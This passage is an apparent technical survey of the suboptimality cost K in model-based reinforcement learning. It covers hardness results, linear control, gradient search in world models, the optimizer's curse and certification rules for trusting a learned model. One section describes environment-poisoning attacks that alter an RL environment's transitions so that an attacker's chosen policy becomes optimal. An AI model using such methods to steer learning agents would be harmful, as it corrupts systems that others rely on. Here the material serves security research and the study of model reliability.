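Boone and Maillard prove that finding a confusing model is NP-complete in general. The problem is to decide whether a given class contains a model whose weighted KL divergence from the reference is below one threshold and whose highest average reward is above another. A computer can check a proposed model quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

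The proof turns the knapsack problem into this question. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a worth, and the task is to reach a target worth without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10, and three items weigh 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 7, 5 and 5. The first item has the most worth per unit of weight, but packing it leaves no room for another, so the total worth is 7. The other two fit together and are worth 10. Choosing items one at a time can therefore miss the best combination, and so can choosing model errors one at a time.

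Boone and Maillard represent each item by a stretch of a ring that the agent travels around forever. At the start of a stretch, the agent moves at random either to a state whose reward equals the item's value or to one with no reward. In the reference model, the probability of reaching the rewarding state is 1/2 for every item. An altered model can "pack" an item by raising this probability to 3/4 and adding a tiny amount to the reward at the start of the stretch. The average reward increases with the total value of the packed items.

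The bonus represents an item's weight. It is the same size for every item, but the reward is noisy, and heavier items have less noise. Less noise makes the bonus easier to detect, so its KL divergence is proportional to the item's weight. The noise is also small enough that this divergence is much larger than the one from changing 1/2 to 3/4. An altered model that stays within the KL limit and reaches the target reward then exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

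Each item is either packed or not, so with 40 items this class contains about a trillion models. This all-or-nothing choice makes the problem hard. If the class also allowed every chance of payment between 1/2 and 3/4 and every smaller bonus, the average reward would be a simple sum and the divergence would be convex, so a standard solver could find the closest model quickly. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the problem is hard for a class that contains all possible transition probabilities.

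The theorem is also about whether any policy can earn enough, while $K$ compares two given policies. This difference matters less, because each model in the proof has only one policy, and a variant of the proof adds a loop with a known reward as the policy to beat. Knapsack is one of the easier NP-complete problems to approximate, since fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best solution. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a good approximation to $K$ is easy to find.

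### One policy against a known value

*Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows any transition probabilities but compares one policy's value with a fixed threshold. For example, a recommendation service may know the value of its current policy from long use and want to know whether a new policy is better. The amount of data needed to decide depends on the smallest change in the transition probabilities, measured by weighted KL divergence, that moves the new policy's value across the threshold. This smallest divergence is $K$ for two policies when one of their values is known.

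Even this problem isn't convex. In an example from the paper, the reward is −0.88 for a visit to state 1 and 0.12 for a visit to state 2 or 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start in each state. In one model, state 1 leads to state 2, where the agent stays forever. In another, state 2 always leads back to state 1, but from state 1 the agent has a 50% chance of reaching state 3, where it stays forever. The policy is worth 0.87 in the first model and 0.13 in the second. In the average of the two models, it is worth −0.15, because the agent can still return from state 2 to state 1 and has only a 25% chance of moving from there to state 3. If the threshold is zero, the policy's value is above it in both models but below it in their average.

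Ariu and colleagues deal with this by fixing the KL budget and searching for the most extreme value within it, as in the table for the two coins. The set of models within a budget is convex, so the only remaining difficulty is the objective. To handle it, they swap the roles of the policy and the dynamics. The fixed policy's choice of action becomes part of the environment, and the next state becomes the decision. Finding the worst dynamics is then a planning problem in what they call a reversed MDP.

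If each state-action pair has its own budget, a gradient method solves the reversed problem. An outer search then looks for the best way to divide the total budget among the pairs. Ariu and colleagues describe the procedure as tractable, although the outer search has to set a budget for every pair.

In related problems, the difficulty depends on the shape of the set of allowed models. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) gives a theorem that finding one policy's worst value is strongly NP-hard when the set is a general polyhedron that links errors in different places. Unlike the knapsack result, this also rules out a fast method for getting arbitrarily close to the answer, unless P equals NP. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the same theorem when discussing a set with a single KL budget weighted by how often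 each state-action pair appears in the data, but the theorem doesn't directly cover that set because its boundaries are curved. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the hardness result doesn't apply to sets that limit the total error by an $L_p$ norm.

With two policies of unknown value, the reversed problem no longer works. The worst next state for a single policy is the one from which it earns least, but a state that is bad for both policies may help or hurt the ranking, depending on which policy reaches it more often. Petrik and colleagues proved that comparing two given policies is NP-hard when each state-action pair has a separate $L_1$ budget. The version with one KL budget is probably hard too, but their proof doesn't cover it.

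Another option is to compute a bound instead of the exact minimum. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere, 2021) considers every model in which the reference's best policy is no longer optimal. It replaces the exact minimum over these models with a formula based on the value gaps and on how much state values vary. The formula never exceeds the true minimum, so it is a lower bound on $K$ for any rival policy. A guarantee needs a lower bound, but this one is loose. For the two coins with an even split of the data, it is at most 0.00125 nats, about a quarter of the true 0.0051.

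### Searching along a line in linear control

The formula for the cart's divergence extends to linear systems with several state coordinates. Let the state follow $x'=Ax+Bu+\text{noise}$, and let the controller be $u=-Fx$, so that the closed loop is $A_F=A-BF$. For a second system with closed loop $\widetilde A_F$ and the same noise covariance $\Omega$, Radji and Maillard show that the divergence per step is

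$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[(A_F-\widetilde A_F)^{\top}\,\Omega^{-1}(A_F-\widetilde A_F)\,\Sigma_F\Big],$$

where $\Sigma_F$ is the long-run covariance of the state in the reference system. No simulation is needed to evaluate this. The hard part is the condition that the other controller must be at least as good.

The method starts by picking a second system in which a different controller is optimal, then follows the line from the reference system to the second one. The original controller has the lower cost at the start of the line, and the new controller has the lower cost at the end. If both controllers keep the system stable along the line, their costs change continuously, so they must be equal somewhere on it. Newton's method usually finds that point in a few steps.

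In the cart's reference system, $a=b=1$ and the best controller is $k=0.618$. If $a$ falls to 0.851 and $b$ stays at 1, the best controller is $k=0.5$. The two controllers perform equally well at $a=0.925$, about halfway along the line. Weighted by the optimal controller's visits, the divergence is 0.0033 nats per step there and 0.0130 at the far end, so the line search cuts the estimate to about a quarter.

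The resulting upper bound on $K$ can be loose. With these weights, the true $K$ for the cart is zero, as the earlier example with $a=0.876$ and $b=0.8$ showed. A line that changes only $a$ never gets near that system. Trying more lines would help only if some of them change $a$ and $b$ together in roughly the right proportion.

Radji and Maillard also offer a faster approximation for small changes. It treats each controller's cost as a quadratic function of the position on the line, so the quadratic formula gives the crossing point. The figures here use a corrected version of the published expansion, which has a sign error. For the cart, the approximation puts the crossing at $a=0.935$ and the divergence at 0.0024 nats, about a quarter below the line search's figure. The original controller still has the lower cost there. An approximate crossing may therefore fall short of a reversal, and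 then its divergence isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on $K$.

The exploration method MED-LQ uses these estimates. As data come in, it fits $A$ and $B$ and generates 128 variants of the fit, each with one matrix entry changed at random. It discards variants that might be unstable somewhere on the line and estimates the divergence needed for a reversal along each of the others. It then blends the changes, giving more weight to those that need less divergence relative to the data collected so far, and uses the best controller for the blend.

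The tests covered simulated systems with 2 to 10 dimensions, including a Boeing 747 and a drone. MED-LQ matched or beat the competing methods on all of them except one industrial system, where it had to start without a stable controller. Some of the competing methods act as if the most favourable plausible system were the true one, and others pick a plausible system at random. No one has yet proved that MED-LQ's regret stays low.

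These results show that rough estimates of $K$ can guide exploration, but not that the estimates are accurate.

### The smallest change that makes a target policy optimal

Environment poisoning, studied in research on the security of reinforcement learning, is a closely related optimisation problem. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest change to an environment's transition probabilities that makes a chosen target policy optimal. The target must outperform every other policy by a margin $\varepsilon$, while a confusing model only has to make the suboptimal policy look as good as the original best one.

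They also measure the size of the change differently. They add up the absolute changes in the transition probabilities at each state-action pair, then combine the pairs with an $L_p$ norm. But they require every transition to keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of its original probability, which limits the KL divergence of the original dynamics from the altered ones to $\log(1/\delta)$ at each pair, or 9.2 nats for the $\delta=0.0001$ used in the experiments. Every solution is therefore a confusing model with a finite KL divergence, and computing that divergence would give an upper bound on $K$.

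Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target policy beats every other policy if it beats its neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. The proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. With 100 states and two actions, this result reduces the number of policies the target must be compared with from about $10^{30}$ to 100.

The problem is still non-convex because it multiplies the transition probabilities by how often each policy visits each state, which also depends on the transitions. It becomes convex if the transitions under the target policy must stay unchanged. The target policy's value in each state is then fixed, and the problem splits into a separate small problem for each action the policy doesn't take.

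The restricted problem is much faster to solve, but its solutions can be much larger than necessary. With four states, the restricted problem took 0.03 seconds and the general problem took 3.3 seconds. With 100 states, they took 1.2 and 157 seconds. The general method isn't exact either. It makes many random changes that raise the target policy's average reward, solves the restricted problem from each starting point, and keeps the best result.

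Sometimes no change to the dynamics can make the target policy optimal by the required margin. For example, if every state gives the same reward, all policies are equally good whatever the transitions are. In the four-state environment, no change worked when the required margin was above 0.85. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the size of any successful change, but the bound is proportional to $\delta$, so at $\delta=0.0001$ it is too close to zero to be a useful guarantee.

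The later paper *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) widens the problem by allowing changes to the rewards and the dynamics together, and by adding discounted rewards. If only the rewards can change, the problem is convex, so for world models that also learn the reward, errors in the reward alone are the easy part of the search. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) handles unknown dynamics, which have to be estimated from samples, and replaces the hard requirement with a penalty for violating it.

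### Gradient search in a neural world model

Radji and Maillard also use a penalty in their search for confusing versions of a neural world model. They start from a copy of the learned model with parameters $\theta$ and adjust the copy's parameters $\tilde\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta,\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(M_\theta\,\|\,M_{\tilde\theta})+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\;V^{\pi^*}(M_{\tilde\theta})-V^{\pi_{\text{sub}}}(M_{\tilde\theta})\big).$$

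The first term keeps the copy close to the original. The second applies only while the optimal policy still has the higher value in the copy, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many nats the first term may grow to close the value gap by one unit of reward.

For the two coins, if the model can be wrong only about the worse one, the right $\lambda$ is 0.417 nats per unit of mean, the rate found earlier. With $\lambda=0.3$, minimising the sum moves the worse coin's probability only from 0.5 to 0.573, short of the 0.6 needed for a tie. With any $\lambda$ above 0.417, the minimum is exactly at 0.6. In a large model nobody knows the right value, so the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during the search.

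Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run both policies in the altered model from 128 starting states.
2. Compute the average KL divergence per step and the gap between the two policies' average rewards. If the suboptimal policy is level or ahead, record the divergence as a candidate for $K$.
3. Adjust the altered model by one gradient step that reduces $\mathcal{L}$.
4. Add 0.1 times the value gap to $\lambda$. The multiplier therefore rises while the optimal policy is ahead and falls when it is behind, but never below zero.

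After 2,500 iterations, the smallest recorded divergence is the estimate of $K$.

The world model has three parts. An encoder turns the robot's position and velocity into a code of 32 or 64 numbers, a dynamics network predicts the next code, and a decoder turns codes back into states. The search changes only the dynamics network. For each number in the code, that network predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the altered model predicts $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ instead, the divergence for that number is

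$$\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{\tilde\sigma^2}-1\right],$$

and the total is the sum over the code.

Under this formula, the search can change a prediction's mean, its variance, or both. Moving the mean by three standard deviations gives an error of 4.5 nats if the variance stays the same, but only 1.15 nats if the variance also becomes ten times as large. The nearest confusing model may therefore predict a wide range of outcomes at a wall, rather than predict with high confidence that the robot passes through.

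The test environment was a U-shaped maze on a 5×5 grid. The reward at each step was minus the robot's distance from the goal, counted along the grid. The optimal policy followed the shortest path. For the suboptimal policy, Radji and Maillard moved a wall, found the shortest path in the changed maze and used it in the original. They trained the world model on 50,000 transitions from random exploration and saved it after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 epochs.

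The search first reversed the ranking after 165 iterations for the model saved at epoch 100, and after 1,506 for the one saved at epoch 500. Radji and Maillard conclude that $K$ rises as a model improves. To see what the search had changed at epoch 500, they ran a random policy in the original and altered models and compared where it went. Most of the maze looked the same. The differences were mostly at the walls, where the altered model opened a shortcut for the suboptimal policy.

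### What the maze experiment measured

The main result is the number of iterations before the first reversal, which need not increase with $K$, a quantity measured in nats. The number of iterations depends on the learning rate, which falls fivefold during the search, and on how fast $\lambda$ grows. If the value gap stayed at 50, for example, $\lambda$ would pass 5,000 after 1,000 iterations, and by then the search would favor a reversal almost regardless of the divergence required. The first confusing model it found could be much further from the reference than the nearest one.

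Radji and Maillard note that the number of iterations rises more slowly at later checkpoints, and compare this to how a good learner's regret grows more slowly over time. But an optimiser's iterations aren't observations of the environment. A slower optimiser would need more iterations to alter the same model, and those extra iterations wouldn't strengthen the evidence for the ranking.

They also plot the divergence, and report that the search reached much higher values in the well-trained models before the suboptimal policy looked as good as the optimal one. This is better evidence, but those values depend on the variances that the network predicts. The published training loss is the squared error of the predicted change in state plus a small penalty on the encoder. Neither term trains the dynamics network to predict the right amount of noise. If training uses sampled predictions, the variances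 would therefore keep shrinking, as in Singh's model of the four-legged robot. The same alteration would then produce a larger divergence, in nats, at epoch 500 than at epoch 100, even if the model were no more accurate. Reporting the variances at each checkpoint would show whether shrinking variances explain the trend.

The estimates may also be far from the minimum. The two policies normally tie at the nearest confusing model, because if the suboptimal policy were well ahead, a model slightly closer to the reference would still reverse the ranking. But for the models saved at epochs 100 and 200, the suboptimal policy went far ahead early in the search and stayed there. The search therefore examined few models near a tie, where the divergence should be smallest.

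A local search gives only an upper bound on $K$. A low bound means the search has found a model close to the reference that ranks the policies the other way. But a bound may be high only because the search missed such a model, so a high bound can't support Radji and Maillard's reading of a high $K$ as a sign that the model is reliable.

Even the upper bound may be unreliable. The algorithm uses 128 runs of each policy to judge whether a reversal has occurred, then keeps the lowest divergence from up to 2,500 attempts. When the optimal policy is barely ahead, it will look level or behind in almost half of these 128-run samples, so some recorded reversals may not be real. Retesting the model with the lowest divergence on fresh runs would fix this. The recorded divergence also doesn't match the definition of $K$, because it is an average per step along runs in the altered model.

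The choice of policies is another problem. By definition, $\pi^*$ should be the best policy in the learned model, but Radji and Maillard take it from the real maze. In a poorly trained model, some third policy might do better than both $\pi^*$ and the suboptimal policy, and then the search measures how hard it is to reverse a comparison that the model's user would never make. The suboptimal policy was also easy to beat, because it stayed trapped near its starting point in the learned model before the search changed anything. The experiment includes no pair of nearly equal policies, which are the hardest to rank.

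The optimal policy mostly stays away from the wall that blocks the shortcut, so altering that wall adds little to the error, whether or not the model is uncertain about it. This could help explain why the changes were concentrated at the walls. Radji and Maillard write that the search exploits the model's uncertainty there, but they don't measure that uncertainty separately.

If $K$ measures how far a ranking can be trusted, a model should misrank pairs with a low $K$ more often than pairs with a high $K$. This is the most important test, and it is still missing. The experiment used one pair of policies in one small maze, and all five saved models ranked that pair correctly before the search began, since otherwise the first reversal would have come immediately. The experiment can therefore show only that the estimate rises during training, as many other quantities do. A better test would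 compute $K$ for many pairs, such as the 990 that Ariq and Ahmad ranked for each of their two tasks, and check whether the pairs the model misranked tend to have a lower $K$.

Radji and Maillard suggest using $K$ to decide where an agent should explore, but their next exploration method does not use it. The method, from *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where an observation would reduce uncertainty the most. The agent computes this bonus with a formula directly from the states visited so far, so it does not need to search for a confusing model. But the bonus does not depend on whether the uncertainty could change which policy is best, and the main reason to compute $K$ is to identify the errors that could.

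## Planning over many policies and certifying a choice

Every value of $K$ so far applies to a comparison between two given policies. A planner compares the optimal policy with every other policy it can find and returns whichever scores highest in the model. With two given policies, the model's errors fall where they do the most damage only by chance. A planner, however, keeps searching until it finds a policy whose score the errors raise relative to the optimal policy's.

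### The nearest of many rivals

For a planner, the relevant $K$ is the smallest one over all suboptimal policies. Suppose four options succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.59, 0.55 and 0.5, and the model can be wrong only about the last three. With a weight of 1 on each, $K$ is 0.0002 nats for the 0.59 option, 0.0051 for the 0.55 option and 0.0204 for the 0.5 option. An error of 0.0002 nats is enough to make the planner choose wrongly.

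That choice would lose only one percentage point of success. A more useful quantity ignores rivals that are nearly as good as the optimal policy. Write $K(\pi)$ for the suboptimality cost of rival $\pi$, with the true dynamics as the reference, and let

$$K_\varepsilon=\inf_{\pi:\;V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}\ge\varepsilon}K(\pi).$$

If the model's error is below $K_\varepsilon$, the policy that scores highest in the model is less than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. In the example, $K_{0.05}$ is 0.0051 nats.

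Checking every rival policy one by one is infeasible in a large environment. If every policy visits every state, the plain minimum can be found by checking only the policies that differ from the optimal one in a single state. This follows from the result about neighbours that Rakhsha and colleagues used for poisoning. The shortcut doesn't work for $K_\varepsilon$, because a change in one state may reduce the return by less than $\varepsilon$.

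We can also ask where the model has to be accurate. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, bound the loss from choosing $\hat\pi$, the best policy in the model:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^{\pi^*}}[\mathrm{TV}]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^{\hat\pi}}[\mathrm{TV}]\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the true and learned predictions, and $\hat d^{\pi}$ is a policy's occupancy in the learned model. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an average distance of 0.001 for both policies, the loss is at most 0.36, out of a maximum value of 10. But nobody knows $\hat\pi$ before planning, or $\pi^*$ even afterwards. The paper therefore replaces both averages with the largest average for any policy. The bound then holds for every possible reward, but the model has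 to be accurate wherever any policy might go.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner can go wrong even if the model's errors don't favour bad policies. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average, even when each estimate is right on average, because the chosen option is usually one whose value was overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner that picks it overestimates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

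A suboptimal policy is more likely to look as good as the optimal one when there are more policies to compare. Suppose one policy is worth 60, every other policy is worth 50, and the learned model's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5.

| Number of rivals | Average score of the top rival | Chance that the best plan scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 92% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 66% |
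| 100 | 62.5 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 12% |

The simulator ranks the best plan above any particular rival 92% of the time, but with 1,000 rivals it puts the best plan on top only about one time in eight. The optimizer's curse is weaker when the true values lie further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced incorrect figures from their original simulation, but this pattern remained.

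Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the inflation of the top score a selection tax. They study surrogate models, which predict the result of an expensive experiment. For errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, they prove that the tax is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates. With 1,000 candidates and $\sigma=5$, this bound is 26, while the tax in the table is 16.2. A million candidates would raise the tax itself only to about 24.

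They also prove that a predictor can explain almost all the variation in the true values and still rank the worst candidate first. This happens when it grossly overrates that candidate and scores enough of the others accurately. The faulty wall in the maze is an error of this sort, because it barely affects the average loss but makes one route look best.

A world model's errors for different policies aren't independent, so the calculation in the table may exaggerate the problem. Ariq and Ahmad measured the effect by drawing pools of candidates from their 45 policies. When the pool grew from 8 to 32, the normalised loss from picking the policy with the highest simulated value rose from 0.047 to 0.083 for the walker. For the cheetah, whose simulated values were nearly right, the loss fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. A larger pool also contains better policies, and with an accurate enough simulator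 this benefit outweighs the curse.

### Why some pair is always reversed

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an imperfect model essentially cannot rank every pair of policies correctly when the set of policies is rich enough. It calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, which is the earlier definition with $\varepsilon=0$.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that neither model gives all the policies the same value and that the two models don't order the policies identically. The policy set must also contain an open subset, which means some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all policies close enough to it. Under these conditions, the two models rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders.

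The result still holds if we consider only policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the optimal value, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The idea behind the proof is geometric. Suppose a delivery robot starts half its runs in room A and half in room B. Its policy is to drive carefully with probability $x$ in room A and $y$ in room B. Careful driving raises the chance of a delivery by 0.20 in room A and by 0.10 in room B, but in the model the increase for room B is 0.12. Apart from a constant, the policy's value is $0.10x+0.05y$ in reality and $0.10x+0.06y$ in the model.

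The gradient of the value is $(0.10, 0.05)$ in reality and $(0.10, 0.06)$ in the model. Because these directions differ slightly, some steps raise the value in the model but lower it in reality. For example, lowering $x$ by 0.11 and raising $y$ by 0.20 increases the model value by 0.001 and decreases the real value by 0.001. The policies before and after this step form a reversed pair.

Such a step exists unless the gradients are aligned at every policy in the region. The paper shows that if they are, all policies have the same ranking under both models. This harder half of the proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole policy space.

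The definition adapts an earlier definition of reward hacking, in which the dynamics are right but the reward function is wrong. The same impossibility holds for rewards on rich policy sets, but the two problems differ on finite sets. Under mild conditions, there is always a reward function that orders a finite set of policies differently from the true one without strictly reversing any pair, for example by treating some unequal policies as ties. A counterexample in the paper shows that a transition model with this property does not always exist. This is because value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, and because those probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

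An imperfect model can still rank every pair in a finite set of policies correctly, as the simulator that gives both gaits a 1% chance of falling does. It also isn't clear how far the theorem applies to policies computed by neural networks, because a network with too few parameters to set every state's action probabilities separately doesn't cover an open set of policies.

The stronger objection is that a reversed pair may not matter. In the delivery example, the most serious reversal is between the policy with $x=0.55$ and $y=0$ and the one with $x=0$ and $y=1$. Their real values differ by 0.005, and their values in the model differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Driving carefully in both rooms is the best policy both in the model and in reality, so a planner would still choose correctly. Because small reversals may be harmless, the paper also derives the safe horizon, up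 to which no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

### Using K as a test of trust

Since some reversals are inevitable, a user needs to know whether the model is right about a particular choice. In principle, the user can check this with $K$. If the model's divergence from the truth, measured with the same weights and in the same direction as $K$, is below $K$, the model's ranking is correct.

The direction is the easiest part to fix. The excess log loss measures KL(true‖learned), but anyone who uses the learned model as the reference normally computes $K$ from KL(learned‖alternative). They can reverse the order and search for the nearest possible truth $Q$ that contradicts the model's ranking:

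$$\inf_{Q}\Big\{\sum_{s,a}d^{D}(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\widehat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big):\;V^{\pi_{\text{sub}}}(Q)\ge V^{\pi^*}(Q)\Big\}.$$

With the data distribution $d^D$ as the weights, the excess log loss can be compared directly with this number. The faulty simulator gives the robot a 90% chance of passing through the wall. The nearest true probability that would contradict its choice is 0.606, which is 0.30 nats away per attempt. If one in 10,000 recorded transitions is at that wall, the limit is 0.00003 nats. The simulator's actual excess is 0.00023 nats, so it correctly fails the test.

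Nobody could carry out this test by reading the training loss. The floor is rarely known, and an uncertainty of even 0.05 nats in it is more than a thousand times the limit. Sampling noise alone would be a serious obstacle, because if the loss on single transitions has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, measuring the average to within 0.00003 nats takes nearly 300 million transitions.

Comparing models on the same recordings removes the floor. Uehara and Sun keep every model in a chosen class whose average log-likelihood is close enough to the best model's. A wrong model can fit the data better than the true model by luck, but the chance that it does so by more than $x$ nats in total is at most $e^{-x}$. For a class of $|\mathcal{M}|$ models, the true model is therefore within $\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ nats of the best fit, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million models and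 a 5% chance of error, the bound is 16.8 nats.

The test is then whether any model within 16.8 nats of the best fit reverses the ranking. If none does, the ranking stands with 95% confidence. For two options with observed success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, certifying the ranking takes about 1,660 tries of each. If the recordings contain no attempts at the wall, every probability of getting through fits them equally well, so the test cannot certify the shortcut. The guarantee depends on the model class containing the true dynamics, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

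The weights must also match. An average loss over the training data is weak evidence about a $K$ weighted by the optimal policy's visits, unless the coverage ratio between those visits and the data is small.

The remaining obstacle is computing $K$. A local search gives only an upper bound on $K$, which can show that a ranking is fragile, but proving that a ranking is safe requires a lower bound.

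Adding divergences along a run gives a lower bound that holds for all rivals with a given value gap at once. The bound also works with the gap in the learned model, which anyone can compute. But it is very conservative. For the two gaits, it was only about a twentieth of the error that reverses the ranking.

### Accepting a change only when the margin is large enough

A more practical approach is to bound the error in the decision itself instead of searching for the nearest confusing model. Zhu and colleagues start with a reference policy that is already in use, and let a planner propose a change based on the world model. Their rule accepts the change only if

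$$S-B-\xi>0,$$

where $S$ is the estimated advantage of the change in the world model, $B$ is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for the error from running only a finite number of simulations. If the predicted advantage exceeds $\xi$ but not $\xi+B$, the change is promising but unproven, and the method collects real evidence about it. If the advantage is no larger than $\xi$, the method leaves the proposal aside.

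$B$ can come from a worst-case bound. Consider a run of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If the model's transition probabilities are always within total variation distance $\delta$ of the true ones, its estimate of the return from taking an action and then following the reference policy is off by at most $\tfrac12H(H-1)\delta$. The estimated difference between two actions can be off by twice that, or $H(H-1)\delta$. With $\delta=0.001$, the proposed action must therefore look better by more than 0.09 over ten steps and by more than 9.9 over 100 steps. If the agent applies the rule at every step and follows the reference policy whenever a proposal fails, its expected return can't be lower than the reference policy's.

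A less pessimistic way to choose $B$ is to calibrate it on past comparisons for which both the predicted and the real advantage are known. In the simplest version, with 99 such comparisons and a 5% target, $B$ is the 95th smallest error. The chance that the rule accepts a harmful change is then at most 5%, plus the chance that the simulations are misleading. This limit is a share of all proposals, so if the rule accepts only a tenth of them, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also requires new proposals to resemble the ones used for calibration, which they may no longer do once a planner searches harder.

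A certificate that covers every transition avoids these problems. Suppose someone tries each of $m$ state-action pairs $n$ times in an environment with $|S|$ states. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every true transition distribution is then within

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{|S|\log2+\log(4m/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the observed frequencies in total variation distance. The same data can certify any number of later comparisons, including those that a planner picks after seeing the data. Let $s$ be the predicted advantage, minus the largest distortion the learned model could really cause, as a fraction of $H(H-1)$. Certifying every comparison with a margin of at least $s$ takes

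$$n>\frac{2}{s^2}\big[|S|\log2+\log(4m/\alpha)\big].$$

In an environment with 16 states, four actions, runs of eight steps and a maximum return of 8, certifying a predicted advantage of 2 with 95% confidence takes about 30,800 samples of each state-action pair, or two million in total. This is true even if the learned model is exactly right. With any method, the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin. Zhu and colleagues prove that distinguishing a true advantage of $+cg$ from one of $-cg$, where $c$ is a fixed scale, requires at least $\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\delta)/(16g^2)$ samples if the error probability is $\delta$ either way. This bound has the same form as the earlier one for identifying the best policy, with $16g^2$ in place of $K$.

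In small test environments with known dynamics, the calibrated rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 proposals. Certifying 200 comparisons with a shared certificate took 664 real queries, whereas certifying each comparison separately took 350,400.

The larger test used language-model agents that call software tools. A separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed revisions to each agent's action and predicted their effects. All the rules were applied to the same proposals. The table shows the two agents' average success rates over three benchmarks.

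| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the world model | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always accept its proposal | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Pessimistic rule | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Consistency rule | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' rule | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always trusting the world model was worse than ignoring it, mainly because the Llama agent's success rate fell from 69.1% to 22.5% on one benchmark. The proposals were still useful when a rule could choose among them.

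Much of the improvement came from estimating the advantage well. A version that used only the predicted advantage reached 84.6% with the Llama agent. The rule reached 87.3% when only $B$ was removed and 90.6% when only $\xi$ was removed. The margins in this test are calibrated estimates, so the results support the rule but don't show that the worst-case certificates are practical for tool use.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

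Uehara and Sun's pessimistic planner scores each policy by its lowest value over the models that fit the recordings well, so no policy can be chosen just because a model error inflates its value. Finding that lowest value is the fixed-budget version of the problem that defines $K$, applied to one policy's value instead of the gap between two policies' values.

The argument for it is short. Let $\underline V^{\pi}$ be the lowest value of policy $\pi$ over the plausible models. If the truth is among them, no policy's real value is below its lowest value. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest such value, so

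$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le V^{\pi^*}-\underline V^{\hat\pi}\le V^{\pi^*}-\underline V^{\pi^*}.$$

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the method underrates the optimal policy. Errors about the other policies drop out, however many there are, which is why the data need to cover only the optimal policy's visits. With $n$ recorded transitions and a finite class of models, Uehara and Sun prove that with probability $1-\delta$

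$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(c'|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The coverage ratio $C$ is the largest possible ratio, over the models in the class, of the squared total variation error where $\pi^*$ goes to the same error on the data. Halving the bound takes four times as much data. Making the effective horizon ten times as long multiplies the bound by 100, and compensating for that takes 10,000 times as much data.

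The method requires a search for the worst plausible model for each policy, which is impractical for neural networks. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, replace it with a contest between a policy and a model. They first fit the model to the recordings, then alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the model to reduce

$$\lambda V^{\pi}(\widehat P)-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\widehat P(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

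The first term lowers the policy's value, and it has the most effect where no recordings constrain the model. The second term keeps the model accurate on the recordings. This method resembles Radji and Maillard's search for a confusing model, except that it lowers one policy's value instead of closing the gap between the values of two policies, and it keeps $\lambda$ fixed.

The method scored 826 in total on 12 data sets from three simulated robots, compared with 694 without the adversarial term and 773 for the best earlier method. These figures come from choosing the best of three settings after trials in the environment. When a rule chose the setting using only offline information, the score was 786. On some data sets, the best setting had no adversarial term.

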